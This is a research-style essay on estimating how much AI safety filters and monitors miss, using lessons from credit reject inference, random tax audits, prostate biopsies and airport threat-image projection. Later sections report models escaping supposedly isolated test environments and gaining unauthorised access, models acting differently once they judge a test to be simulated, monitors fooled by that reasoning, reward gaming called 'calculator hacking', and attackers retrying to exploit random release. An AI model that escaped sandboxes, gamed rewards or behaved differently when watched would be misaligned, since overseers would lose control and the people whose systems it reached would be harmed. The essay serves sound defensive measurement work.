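*Reject inference* means guessing whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so that the lender can include them when it trains or tests a credit-scoring model. The crudest method labels every rejected applicant a defaulter. Hard cutoff augmentation trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to score the rejected ones, and labels those above a chosen risk level as defaulters. Parcelling groups rejected applicants by score and labels a share of each group as defaulters, usually a larger share than defaulted among accepted applicants with similar scores. A lender normally cannot check any of these guesses.

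Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, were able to check them using data on 59,593 applications to Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 of these at random, including some it would normally have refused. Default here means falling at least three months behind on repayments.

| Applicants | Number | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in the usual way | 39,579 | 39% |
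| Rejected | 18,047 | Unknown |
| Approved at random | 1,967 | 66% |

The margin of error on the 66% is about two percentage points. Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants, so the dataset must leave out many rejections. If 39% of the people it would have accepted defaulted, then so did 73% to 84% of those it would have rejected. Labelling all the rejected applicants as defaulters would therefore be wrong for 16% to 27% of them, and this method produced the worst model in the comparison.

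The researchers then tested ways of predicting how well a new scoring model would perform on all applicants, and compared each prediction with the model's performance on the random sample. The models scored about 0.8 on ranking, where guessing would score 0.5. The last column concerns the default rate among the applicants the model rates safest.

| Evidence used for the prediction | Typical error, ranking score | Typical error, default rate |
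|---|---|---|
| Accepted loans only | 0.123 | 3.6 points |
| Accepted loans, reweighted | 0.128 | 3.2 points |
| Doubly robust method | Not applicable | 11.7 points |
| Accepted loans plus simulated outcomes for rejected applicants | 0.011 | 1.3 points |

Reweighting barely helped. The doubly robust method, which worked well in Dudík and colleagues' tests, did worst on default rates. Kozodoi and colleagues, who had to adapt the method for lending, attribute its poor performance to the difficulty of predicting outcomes from 2,409 recorded features. Lending also lacks the known pass probabilities that make the method reliable when cases are released at random.

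The most accurate approach, which they call Bayesian evaluation, works as follows:

1. Take the old scoring model's estimate of each rejected applicant's chance of default.
2. Draw a random outcome for each rejected applicant using that chance.
3. Score the new model on the real outcomes of accepted applicants and the simulated outcomes of rejected ones.
4. Repeat with new draws and average the results.

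This is somewhat circular, since a new model that agrees with the old one will tend to score well. In simulations with known outcomes, Bayesian evaluation still beat testing on accepted loans alone, even when the researchers badly corrupted the old model's estimates. In one simulation, the true default rate was about 21%, but the estimate from accepted loans alone was 1.4%. Bayesian evaluation reduced the typical error from 20 percentage points to 9, which is still far from exact.

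Reject inference helped less with training. The researchers' own method raised the ranking score from 0.798 to 0.817, while no established method exceeded 0.804. Their method discards the rejected applicants who look most and least like accepted ones, then labels only those remaining for whom a simple model is confident. Labeling every rejected applicant produced weaker models because the harm from wrong guesses outweighed the benefit of covering more people. In a calculation with assumed loan sizes and interest rates, better training raised profit by up to 2.1 cents per dollar lent, and better evaluation raised it by up to 5.7 cents.

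An AI operator could borrow the simulation method by estimating, for each blocked harmful input, the chance that the output monitor would flag it. The operator would need a separate model for these estimates, because a filter's scores do not predict whether the monitor would flag an input, whereas Monedo's old scores did predict the missing outcome.

Monedo's random sample of 3% of applications was enough to tell good corrections from bad ones. An operator could likewise release a small random sample of blocked inputs, use it to choose a correction, and apply that correction to the rest of its logs. It would have to process far more traffic than Monedo to collect enough bad cases, because two-thirds of Monedo's random borrowers defaulted, while only one blocked input in eleven is harmful in the running example. Lenders also find out clearly within months whether a borrower defaults, and they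 can lose at most the money they lent. Someone whose prompt is blocked can rewrite it and try again within seconds, which a loan applicant can't do with a credit history.

### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits tax returns in two ways. In operational audits, which aim to collect unpaid tax, it picks returns that look likely to be wrong, and examiners concentrate on specific issues. For the National Research Program, it picks returns at random within groups defined by features such as income and tax credits, and examiners go through each return almost line by line.

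*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IRS uses the random audits, not the operational ones, to estimate how much tax individuals underreport and to train a risk score that helps it choose operational audits. A score trained only on operational audits would learn nothing about kinds of evasion that the previous score rated safe. Stripe had the reverse problem when it trained a fraud model only on charges that the previous model had allowed.

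*Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, gives the results of the random audits for 2014 and 2015. Of taxpayers who reported income from a business they owned alone, 28% reported it correctly and about 65% understated it, by an average of $13,500. Another 1.9 million taxpayers reported losses or no income, and audits moved about 37% of them into a higher income category, sometimes a much higher one. Reported income is therefore an unreliable guide to who is wealthy, but the IRS has to use it to sort returns for sampling. An AI company has the same problem if it relaxes safeguards for users who say they are security researchers. It could check a random sample of those accounts to roughly estimate how many of these claims are false.

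### What the auditors themselves miss

Even a line-by-line audit can miss income. The IRS adjusts for this with *detection-controlled estimation*, a technique that the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed. It treats each audit result as the amount the taxpayer underreported multiplied by the share the examiner found. A single audit isn't enough to separate the two, so the technique compares results across examiners who handle similar returns.

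Suppose three examiners each audit 100 similar returns and find averages of $1,000, $800 and $600 in unreported tax per return. If the returns are alike, the second examiner found 80% of what the first would have found, and the third found 60%. The average across all three was $800, so the estimate of unreported tax rises by a quarter, to $1,000 per return. The IRS makes this adjustment separately for individual lines or groups of lines on the tax form, and controls for other differences between returns. It generally needs each examiner to have audited at least 15 returns with the line in question.

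The adjustment is very large:

| Annual underreporting, 2014–2016 | Found by examiners | After adjustment | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All individual income tax | $145 billion | $278 billion | 52% |
| Income from sole-owner businesses | $34 billion | $80 billion | 43% |

Nearly half of the official estimate of individual underreporting is therefore money that no examiner found. A larger sample would still need this adjustment. B. Erard & Associates' *Compliance Measurement and Workload Selection with Operational Audit Data* notes that an earlier programme of random audits, covering about 50,000 individual returns, also needed a substantial correction for what examiners missed.

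The adjustment can be wrong in either direction. It measures every examiner against a hypothetical best one, so the estimate will be too low if there are problems that all examiners miss. In a pilot on returns with incomes above $30 million, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally identified different problems than the usual examiners did. Deloitte's *IRS random audits underestimate noncompliance among high-income taxpayers, new report says* (2021) describes a working paper, two of whose authors worked at the IRS, which concluded that random audits miss a substantial part of evasion at the top of the income scale. The estimate will be too high if the examiners who appear to be best are disallowing legitimate claims. IRS officials told GAO that they could not easily test the adjustment in the field, because they cannot audit the same taxpayer twice.

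An AI company could test it by giving the same stored conversation to several reviewers. It could also assign conversations to reviewers at random, which would make their caseloads comparable. But the method would work badly on traffic where harm is rare. In the running example, 10,000 conversations that neither layer flagged would contain fewer than one harmful case on average. A reviewer who wrongly marked one in 1,000 harmless conversations as harmful would report about ten. In the calculation, that careless reviewer would appear to be the best detector, and everyone else would appear to be missing nearly all the harm. The company would have to confirm each reported case before comparing reviewers, and the estimate would still omit harm that no reviewer could recognise.

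### Choosing audits while estimating the total

Random audits spend examiners' time on many honest taxpayers. Henderson and colleagues, who included IRS staff, asked whether one set of audits could both recover money and estimate the total owed. They tested selection methods on random audits from 2006 to 2014. They treated the audited returns as the whole population, so they knew what every audit would have found.

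Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered a lot of money but gave a substantially biased estimate of total underpayment. Training a model on such audits cannot correct its predictions for returns that it wrongly rates as safe. Adding even a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias but did not guarantee that it was zero.

Their own method, *Adaptive Bin Sampling*, does guarantee an unbiased estimate. A model predicts the underpayment on each return, and the method groups returns with similar predictions into bins. For each audit, it draws a bin at random, favouring the riskier ones, and then draws a return at random from that bin. Imagine 10,000 returns and a budget of 100 audits:

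| Bin | Returns | Chance of drawing the bin | Expected audits | Each audit counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 7,000 | 10% | 10 | 700 returns |
| Medium risk | 2,500 | 30% | 30 | 83 returns |
| High risk | 500 | 60% | 60 | 8.3 returns |

The weights are the inverse-probability weights an operator would use for released inputs. A single setting controls how strongly the method favours risky bins. Raising it recovers more money but makes the estimate noisier. In the tests, the method recovered about as much as its competitors, but its estimates varied more.

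This design transfers well to human review of AI conversations. Reviewers with a fixed budget want to find dangerous users and learn how much the monitors miss, and the design lets them do both by reading the same conversations. The company would have to decide how much finding one kind of harm is worth compared with another, whereas the IRS can count everything in dollars.

The IRS has since adopted a related design. Its random sample had shrunk from about 14,000 returns a year to 4,000, and a machine-learning model now helps choose which returns to include. In 2021 the IRS drew 1,500 returns from groups covering all taxpayers and 2,500 from returns with a high predicted tax change. GAO found that the agency had dropped its old sampling method before fully evaluating the new one, and had not written a plan for doing so. The smaller sample contains fewer than 500 returns a year claiming one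 major tax credit, down from more than 2,500. For a simple random sample, a cut of that size would more than double the margin of error.

Tax authorities can use estimates that are several years old. The IRS published its estimate of noncompliance for 2014–2016 in October 2022, and its projection for 2021 assumes that compliance rates stayed the same. That is a fair assumption because the share of taxes that Americans pay voluntarily and on time stayed between 82% and 85% for two decades. An AI company could not assume that misuse in 2026 resembles misuse in 2020.

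Taxpayers respond to what the authorities can see. They misreport about 1% of income when employers or others report most of it to the IRS, and 55% when others report little or none of it. But they file once a year and may wait a long time to learn whether the IRS noticed. Someone testing an AI filter gets an answer in seconds, so by the time random checks reveal a weakness, it may matter much more than it did when the checks were made.

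### Biopsies after a normal test

Doctors screen men for prostate cancer with a physical examination and a blood test for a protein called prostate-specific antigen (PSA). They traditionally recommended a biopsy if PSA was above 4 nanograms per millilitre or the examination was abnormal. Men with normal results rarely had a biopsy, so studies of the PSA test were subject to verification bias.

Mistry and Cable (2003), in *Meta-Analysis of Prostate-Specific Antigen and Digital Rectal Examination as Screening Tests*, combined 13 studies of this kind and calculated that PSA had a sensitivity of 72%. The studies could count a cancer as missed by PSA only if the physical examination had led to a biopsy. Mistry and Cable warned that this could bias the result, and cited two studies that used a lower PSA cut-off for biopsies. Those two studies found more cancers in men with readings below 4, and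 only 62% of the cancers they found were in men with readings above 4.

The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial enrolled 18,882 American men aged 55 or over to test whether the drug finasteride prevents prostate cancer. The men had annual tests for seven years, after which the researchers offered a biopsy to everyone without a cancer diagnosis, whatever their test results. Coltman, Crawford and colleagues (2004), in *Prevalence of prostate cancer among men with a prostate-specific antigen level*, reported on 2,950 men in the placebo group who had never had an abnormal result. Biopsies found cancer in 449 of them, or 15.2%. The share rose from 6.6% of men with a prostate-specific antigen (PSA) level of 0.5 or less to 26.9% of those with a level between 3.1 and 4.0, so even the lowest readings did not rule out cancer.

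In *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level*, Ankerst, Chi and colleagues used the placebo group to calculate what different PSA cut-offs would catch.

| Lowest PSA that counts as abnormal | Cancers flagged | Men without cancer flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 83.4% | 61.1% |
| 2.1 | 52.6% | 27.5% |
| 3.1 | 32.2% | 13.3% |
| 4.1 | 20.5% | 6.2% |

At the usual cut-off, the test caught about 20% of cancers, compared with the 72% that selected data had suggested. The false alarm rate was 6.2%, close to the 6.8% in the earlier studies. When doctors follow up mainly on alarms, one would expect the resulting data to be much less accurate about misses than about false alarms.

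Part of the drop also comes from the trial's entry rule, which admitted only men with a PSA of 3 or less and so left out many men whose cancers the test would have caught at once. This rule acted as an upstream filter, so the 20.5% is closer to conditional recall than to stand-alone recall.

Many men also went without the final biopsy. *Finasteride Concentrations and Prostate Cancer Risk* reports that the trial had a diagnosis or a final biopsy for 63% of the placebo group and 59.6% of the finasteride group, close to the 60% its designers expected. *Factors associated with adherence to an end of study biopsy* reports that men were more likely to have the biopsy if they had kept to the trial's schedule or were in good health. Of the 8,575 men whom Ankerst and colleagues studied, 5,587 had at least one biopsy, and 1,225 of those had cancer. Without any assumption about the other 2,988, the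 share with cancer could be anywhere from 14% to 49%. The researchers avoided most of the guesswork in the Begg–Greenes correction, but they still had to assume that men who declined resembled those who accepted.

AI users don't have to agree to each check in this way, but a company may be unable to store or read some customers' conversations. Its random sample then represents only the other customers, and the company should report how much traffic the sample leaves out.

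The misses in the trial were not equally serious, as only 67 of the 449 cancers were of the more aggressive grades. An editorial that Zepf summarised in *Tips from Other Journals* said that a 15% cancer rate was unsurprising, since autopsies often find undetected cancers, and that cancers in men with low PSA are less likely to be clinically significant. PSA was better at identifying the most aggressive cancers, with a ranking score of 0.827, than at identifying cancer of any grade, with a score of 0.678. An AI monitor's recall will likewise depend on whether reviewers count every minor breach of policy as a miss, so they should record each breach's severity and calculate recall separately for the serious cases.

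A biopsy gives a clearer answer than most reviewers can give about an ambiguous conversation, and tumours, unlike people trying to evade a filter, don't adapt to stay under a PSA cut-off. Cancer was also common enough that a few thousand biopsies found hundreds of missed cases, whereas the same number of unflagged conversations in the running example would probably contain no harmful input.

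## Risks of live release and re-running blocked inputs in isolation

Random pass-through gives an unbiased estimate of a monitor's recall, but it requires the operator to let through requests that its own filter has marked as harmful. If the later layers fail, a user gets dangerous help that the filter would have prevented, and other people may be harmed.

Every filter already carries some risk of letting harmful inputs through. In the running example, the filter misses 100 harmful inputs per million because a stricter threshold would block more harmless ones. Releasing 1% of blocked inputs lets through nine more, which the filter had flagged. Someone hurt by a released request could reasonably ask why the company overrode its own filter, and measuring the monitor is a poor justification if a safer test would have measured the same thing. Stripe can more easily justify its released card charges,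 because the harm is a loss of money that someone can repay.

### Weighing the harm against what the test reveals

The expected harm from a release is a product of five quantities:

expected harm = blocked inputs × release rate × share harmful × later layers' miss rate × average severity

In the running example, a 1% release lets 99 of the 9,900 blocked inputs through to the monitor. Nine are harmful and the monitor misses 5% of such inputs, so on average 0.45 harmful inputs get past both layers. A 10% release raises that to 4.5. The operator doesn't know the miss rate beforehand, because the test is meant to measure it. A cautious operator would plan as if the monitor missed everything, start with a low release rate and raise it as results arrive.

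The benefit of measuring the monitor's recall on blocked inputs depends on whether the result could change a decision. That recall matters only if the company might loosen the filter or the filter might break.

Suppose the company wants to switch to the lenient filter described earlier, which passes 300 more harmful inputs per million. The switch would help many harmless users, and the company would accept up to 60 extra misses per million inputs in return. It thinks the monitor is probably good at catching the extra harmful inputs, but it isn't sure.

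| Monitor's recall on the extra harmful inputs | Chance, in the company's view | Extra misses per million inputs | Net benefit of switching, measured in misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 30 | +30 |
| 50% | 20% | 150 | −90 |

Switching without a test would prevent a net 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 90 = 6 misses per million inputs on average. If the company tests first and switches only if the monitor is good, it would prevent an average of 0.8 × 30 = 24. Knowing whether the monitor is good would therefore prevent 18 more misses per million inputs on average.

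To find out, the company could release a tenth of those 300 inputs from a million inputs of traffic, so that about 30 harmful inputs reach the monitor. If the company switches only when the monitor catches at least 22 of them, its chance of choosing wrongly is below 1% whether the monitor is good or weak. The test would let about three harmful inputs past a good monitor and 15 past a weak one, or 5.4 on average. The expected benefit of a better choice would outweigh that harm after about 300,000 further inputs.

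This calculation favours testing so strongly because it counts every miss equally and compares the live test with having no information about which monitor is better. If an offline test could distinguish the two monitors just as well, the live release would add 5.4 expected misses and no useful information. The people harmed by those misses would also have had no say in the decision.

### Attackers who keep trying

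An attacker can exploit random release by trying repeatedly, like the fraudster who retries a card. If each attempt gets a new draw and the release rate is 1%, someone who sends 200 blocked requests has a 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, chance of getting at least one through. Attackers already send hundreds of variations of a prompt, but normally one of them has to find a weakness in the filter, whereas random release can let one through even if the filter catches them all.

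Using one fixed draw per account removes this reward for persistence. It works like the daily draw described earlier but never changes, so an account has a 1% chance of having its blocked requests released, however often it tries. An attacker who sends 200 blocked requests gets two releases on average under either design, but with the fixed draw either all 200 are released or none are.

| Releases the attacker needs, out of 200 attempts | New draw for each attempt | Fixed draw for the account |
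|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 87% | 1% |
| At least 5 | 5% | 1% |
| At least 20 | Practically zero | 1% |

A fixed draw is much safer if one answer is enough to do harm, but worse if the harm takes a long series of answers, because an attacker in the released 1% gets all of them. The operator can prevent this by releasing only one blocked request per account and recording a pass probability of zero for the rest. The estimate then covers only each account's first blocked request.

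If the operator repeats the draw daily, persistence still helps an attacker but takes much longer. At 1% a day, the attacker needs 200 days to reach the same 87% chance.

The software could instead base the draw on the text of the request. This stops someone from getting new draws by sending the same text from many accounts, but changing one word produces a new draw unless the software groups similar texts together. If the draw is based on the account, rewording the request doesn't change it, but switching accounts does. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* warns that the most sophisticated misuse can be spread across many sessions and accounts. It also describes attackers using credentials stolen from business customers, in which case the attacker gets the victim's draw. Basing the draw on something harder to multiply than an account, such as a verified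 organisation or payment card, would help with misuse spread across accounts but not with stolen credentials.

### Requests that an operator should never release

Average severity hides large differences between requests. In the earlier example, ten of the blocked harmful inputs are requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. Suppose a miss on one of these does 1,000 times as much harm as a miss on any other, and the monitor misses both kinds equally often. Excluding these ten from a release then removes 92% of the expected harm but only about 1% of the harmful cases.

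Releasing these inputs would also reveal little. At a 1% release rate, the service would release one for every ten million inputs it receives. Collecting the 300 cases needed to show a miss rate below 1% would take three billion inputs, and the operator could not undo or compensate for the harm from any misses.

The exclusion has to be broad because the software that categorises requests makes mistakes. If it recognises nine of the ten weapons requests, the one it misses stays in the release pool and accounts for more than half of the remaining expected harm. It would be safer to exclude every blocked request about biology, chemistry or nuclear material, including the many that are probably harmless.

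As a result, the operator has no live estimate of recall for the categories where a failure would be worst, and recall there could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The operator should state which categories its recall figure excludes, since a monitor that catches 95% of blocked fraud requests may do much worse on biology.

### Re-running blocked requests offline

An operator can avoid most of these risks by keeping the block in place and running the request again on a separate system:

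1. Draw a random sample of blocked requests, including those too dangerous to release.
2. Send each one to the same version of the model, with the same instructions and conversation history, on a system with no outside connections.
3. Run the later monitors on the model's answer, and on its internal activations if a monitor needs them.
4. Have reviewers or a grading model judge whether the answer was harmful.
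5. Store the verdicts under restricted access. The user who sent the request never receives the answer.

This is an *isolated re-run*. An AI company can do one because it can copy both the request and the model, whereas a court cannot release a copy of a defendant to see whether the copy returns for trial.

Because the answers reach no user, the company can re-run as many blocked inputs as computing time and reviewers' time allow, rather than only 1% or 10%. In the running example, it could re-run all 9,900 and get the monitor's output for all 900 harmful ones.

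Re-runs can also show how often the same request gets a harmful answer, while a live release shows only one outcome. Language models choose words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and give a harmful answer the next time. Suppose a company re-runs each of the 900 harmful requests ten times, and 5% of the 9,000 runs produce a harmful answer that the monitor misses. If every request has the same 5% chance, someone who tries one of them 20 times has a 64% chance of getting a harmful answer past the monitor. If 45 requests succeed every time and the other 855 never do, trying again makes no difference. One run per request would give about 5% in both cases, but repeated runs can distinguish them.

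### What a re-run can and cannot reproduce

The best evidence on how closely re-runs match real use comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the study of replayed ChatGPT conversations described earlier. It covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, and fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates. All the conversations had reached a model, so the study doesn't directly test re-runs of blocked requests.

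Most predictions for GPT-5.4 and two earlier models were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the re-runs predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as in the previous model did about as well overall. The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming a training reward that OpenAI had first seen in GPT-5.1. The re-runs predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as many.

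To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also re-ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The model and the kind of conversation were the same, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the test system. The largest errors came mainly from the test system, especially from tools that depend on outside information. With a perfect copy of the production system, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

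Before relying on re-runs of blocked inputs, an operator can re-run some requests that passed the filter and compare the results with the live ones it already has. If the monitor caught 40% of harmful passed requests live but catches 60% in the re-run, something in the test system is wrong. A close match is encouraging, but blocked requests might depend more on tools or other features that the isolated copy doesn't reproduce accurately.

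If a filter blocks the opening request, the user never sees an answer or replies to it. OpenAI's re-runs stop after one reply, and in preliminary experiments, longer ones didn't meaningfully improve the predictions. This result may not hold for attackers, who often work towards a harmful answer over many messages. A company could have another language model play the user, but *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for real ones. They asked more questions and were more polite than the people it compared them with in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) proposes scoring simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely they resemble real users, and tested 31 of them against 451 people on 165 tasks. Neither study covered people trying to misuse a model, who are presumably the users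 an overly polite simulator would imitate worst.

**Live tools.** An agent that searched the web last month would find different pages if it were re-run today. If its task was to change files or send messages, the operator can't let it do so again. One solution is to have a language model invent the tools' responses. Anthropic did this when it re-ran parts of its own models' transcripts, and cautions that invented responses cannot perfectly reproduce the original environment. It also started the re-runs partway through a task, so some of the misbehaviour in them may have been the model continuing what it had already begun.

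Re-running a blocked request on a newer model shows how the newer model responds. That is useful before a launch, which was OpenAI's purpose, but it can't establish what the old model would have done or whether a monitor would have caught it. Activation monitors are even more sensitive to model changes because they read the internal state of one particular model. Blocked requests are therefore best re-run within days, while the same model, instructions and monitors are still in use.

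An agent may act differently if it notices that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures this in two ways. The first counts how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it is being tested. The second tests whether the model can tell test records from real ones when asked directly, using records of the institute's staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A model can be good at telling them apart and still never mention it. In OpenAI's study, models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in re-runs of real conversations as in ordinary use, and far less often than in traditional tests. This is a strong argument for re-running real requests instead of writing new ones.

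A model that recognises a test might behave well because it expects someone to be watching, or badly because it thinks nothing around it is real. When Anthropic tested two newer models in a simulated cybersecurity exercise, the models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems.

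The same belief can mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran several of its monitors over stored transcripts of earlier incidents. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning missed one incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated and the harm wasn't real. In an isolated re-run, a model that writes "this is a sandbox" would be correct. A monitor could then dismiss behaviour it would have flagged in a live conversation, and the re-run would understate the monitor's recall.

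A re-run can also miss faults in the production system itself. While testing Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could act as effective jailbreaks. A clean offline copy may not contain those bugs. If a configuration error has switched off a monitor for some live traffic, recall measured on the copy will still look good.

The operator can correct for some of these problems by combining re-runs with a small live release. Suppose the monitor flags 873 of 900 harmful inputs in the re-run. A 10% live release includes 90 of those inputs, of which the monitor flagged 87 in the re-run but only 85 live. The doubly robust method multiplies this difference of two by ten and subtracts the result from 873, which gives an estimate of 853 flags if all 900 inputs were released live. The true number is 855. The correction works only for categories the operator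 is willing to release, so the operator can't use it to check re-runs of the most dangerous requests.

### Shadow runs on live traffic

In a *shadow run*, like the one mentioned earlier for Anthropic's classifier cascade, the monitor scores real conversations without acting on them, so there is no need to invent users or tools. But when an active filter blocks an input before the model answers, the monitor has no answer to score, so a shadow run behind that filter leaves the same gap in the evidence.

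The 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported for the month from 1 December 2025 combines correct flags with false alarms:

flag rate = share harmful × recall + share harmless × false alarm rate

Since neither term can be negative, false alarms cannot have exceeded 0.05% of queries. The flag rate constrains recall much less. It amounts to 500 flags per million queries. If 1,000 queries per million were harmful, as in the running example, the cascade could have caught at most half of them, and fewer if any flags were false alarms. If only 100 per million were harmful, its recall could have been anything from 0% to 100%. To narrow that range, someone would have to label both the flagged queries and a sample of the unflagged ones.

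The paper compares the final cascade's 0.05% rate with a 0.38% refusal rate reported for an earlier generation of classifiers. But its own version of that earlier design refused only 0.073% of production queries, and two intermediate designs refused 0.036% and 0.038%. Those rates come from different periods, so small differences may reflect changes in traffic. The final cascade's main advantages over the intermediate designs are that it uses less compute and did better in attack tests, since its flag rate is no lower than theirs.

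The rate could also change once the cascade starts to block. During a shadow run, the new classifier doesn't block requests, so users don't reword them to get around it.

### Checking that the isolation works

Re-running blocked inputs offline is safe only if the test environment has no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that models in supposedly isolated tests had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environments. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open without either company knowing. Anthropic looked for the problem only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment, and the earliest incident Anthropic found dated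 from January.

The models were running without the usual cybersecurity safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities. Re-runs of blocked requests have the same weakness, since the operator turns off a filter and then gives the model the requests that the filter rated most dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

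Reading records afterwards is a poor way to find such a fault. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access. A review of a random 1% of those runs would have had a 6% chance of including any of the six. The faulty configuration existed before the models used it, and Anthropic says carefully checking every access path beforehand would have helped reveal it sooner.

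Anthropic now asks partners who test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to:

- block internet access by default, allow a connection only to the model itself, and verify this before every evaluation;
- have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox;
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during the run, and end the run if it goes out of bounds.

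The escape test matters because checking settings is not always enough. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown software vulnerability, not through a connection that someone had left open.

Anthropic also wants prompts to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of making claims about the environment that may be false. But in a re-run, adding an instruction that the original request didn't have may change the model's answer, so the re-run no longer measures quite the same thing. The operator should enforce as much of the isolation as possible outside the model, without changing the prompt.

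Many re-runs need no tools. If a monitor judges written answers to chat requests, the model can generate those answers on a machine with no network connection, and the main danger is that someone steals or leaks them. Re-running agents is riskier, and the risk grows as the tools become more realistic. Simulated tools are the sensible default for blocked agent requests, even though they make the results less accurate.

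### Keeping the blocked requests

A company can re-run only the requests it has kept. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule on 9 June 2026 and applied it by default even to business customers whose contracts had previously let them avoid storage. A month is long enough to re-run requests on the same model, but too short to collect a large set of rare cases for testing future monitors.

If Anthropic's two-year retention limit for flagged requests also covers blocked ones, the company will delete ordinary passed requests long before blocked ones. It would then have to compare live and re-run results on passed traffic within the first month and save the result.

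Some customers objected to the 30-day rule. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data conflicted with privacy rules, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an alternative that lets customers keep the data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems still scan the data for misuse, but warnings go to the customer and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with no retention. According to The Stack, OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

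These arrangements protect confidential work but make blocked requests harder to study. Requests that aren't retained can't be re-run. When the customer stores the requests, Anthropic has the model but not the requests, so the two could agree to run the test inside the customer's cloud account and share only the totals, such as how many harmful answers the monitor caught. Without such agreements, the results will leave out many banks, hospitals and law firms. Their traffic isn't necessarily safe, since some of the misuse Anthropic has seen came through stolen business credentials.

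OpenAI's study had similar gaps. The researchers used conversations only from people who allowed their data to be used for improving models, and removed identifying information first. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. They also started from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and got weaker but still informative predictions. A company that can't keep its customers' blocked requests could run its filter over a public collection like this and re-run the requests it blocks. This would use no confidential data, but the mix of requests would differ from the company's own.

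Re-runs can also create new sensitive material. If the model answers a request for dangerous instructions, the company then holds the instructions as well as the request. For the most severe categories, the company could score each answer as the model writes it, keep only the verdicts and delete the text. But human reviewers could not then check the grading model's judgements, and the company would have to generate the answers again to test a new monitor.

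## Planted test cases and overlapping detections

Harmful inputs that get past every layer are so rare that a random sample contains hardly any of them. An operator can instead insert its own harmful inputs, called *planted cases*, and count how many each layer catches. Nobody has to label these cases because the operator already knows they are harmful, and any dangerous answer goes back to the operator. Without planting anything, an operator can also use the number of cases that two layers both caught to estimate how many they both missed.

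### Threat images in airport scanners

Many airports use planted cases every day. *Threat image projection* software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. The screener reading the scan presses a button when they see something suspicious. If the software planted the item, it displays a message saying so, and the screener checks the bag again without the planted image. The hit rate, or recall, is the share of planted images that a screener catches.

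Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the hit rates with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower share than they caught of the planted images. The planted images were useful for comparing screeners, but they overstated how much screeners would catch. (The 79% also depends on how difficult the airport made its covert tests.)

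While the average hit rate was below 90%, about 100 planted images per screener were enough to compare screeners fairly reliably. By the last half-year, screeners were catching more of the images, and an equally reliable comparison took 189 per screener. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. An AI developer that uses planted cases to compare monitors would also need to keep replacing the easy ones.

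Some planted images look fake. In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger's *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners rated 600 of them and judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), measured how much the flaws helped screeners find threats. Screeners found a threat more easily if it lay at an odd angle to the other items in the bag. Without such images, the airport's miss rate on planted threats would have risen from 11.7% to 12.8%. The change is small, so obvious visual flaws may explain little of the gap between planted and real threats.

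### People miss what they rarely see

Planting test cases also affects the people being tested. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search simulated bags. According to Medical Xpress (2013), players found 92% of the targets that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of the 30 rarest targets. Half of all searches contained a target, so players had no general reason to stop looking carefully, and they missed particular items because they rarely saw them.

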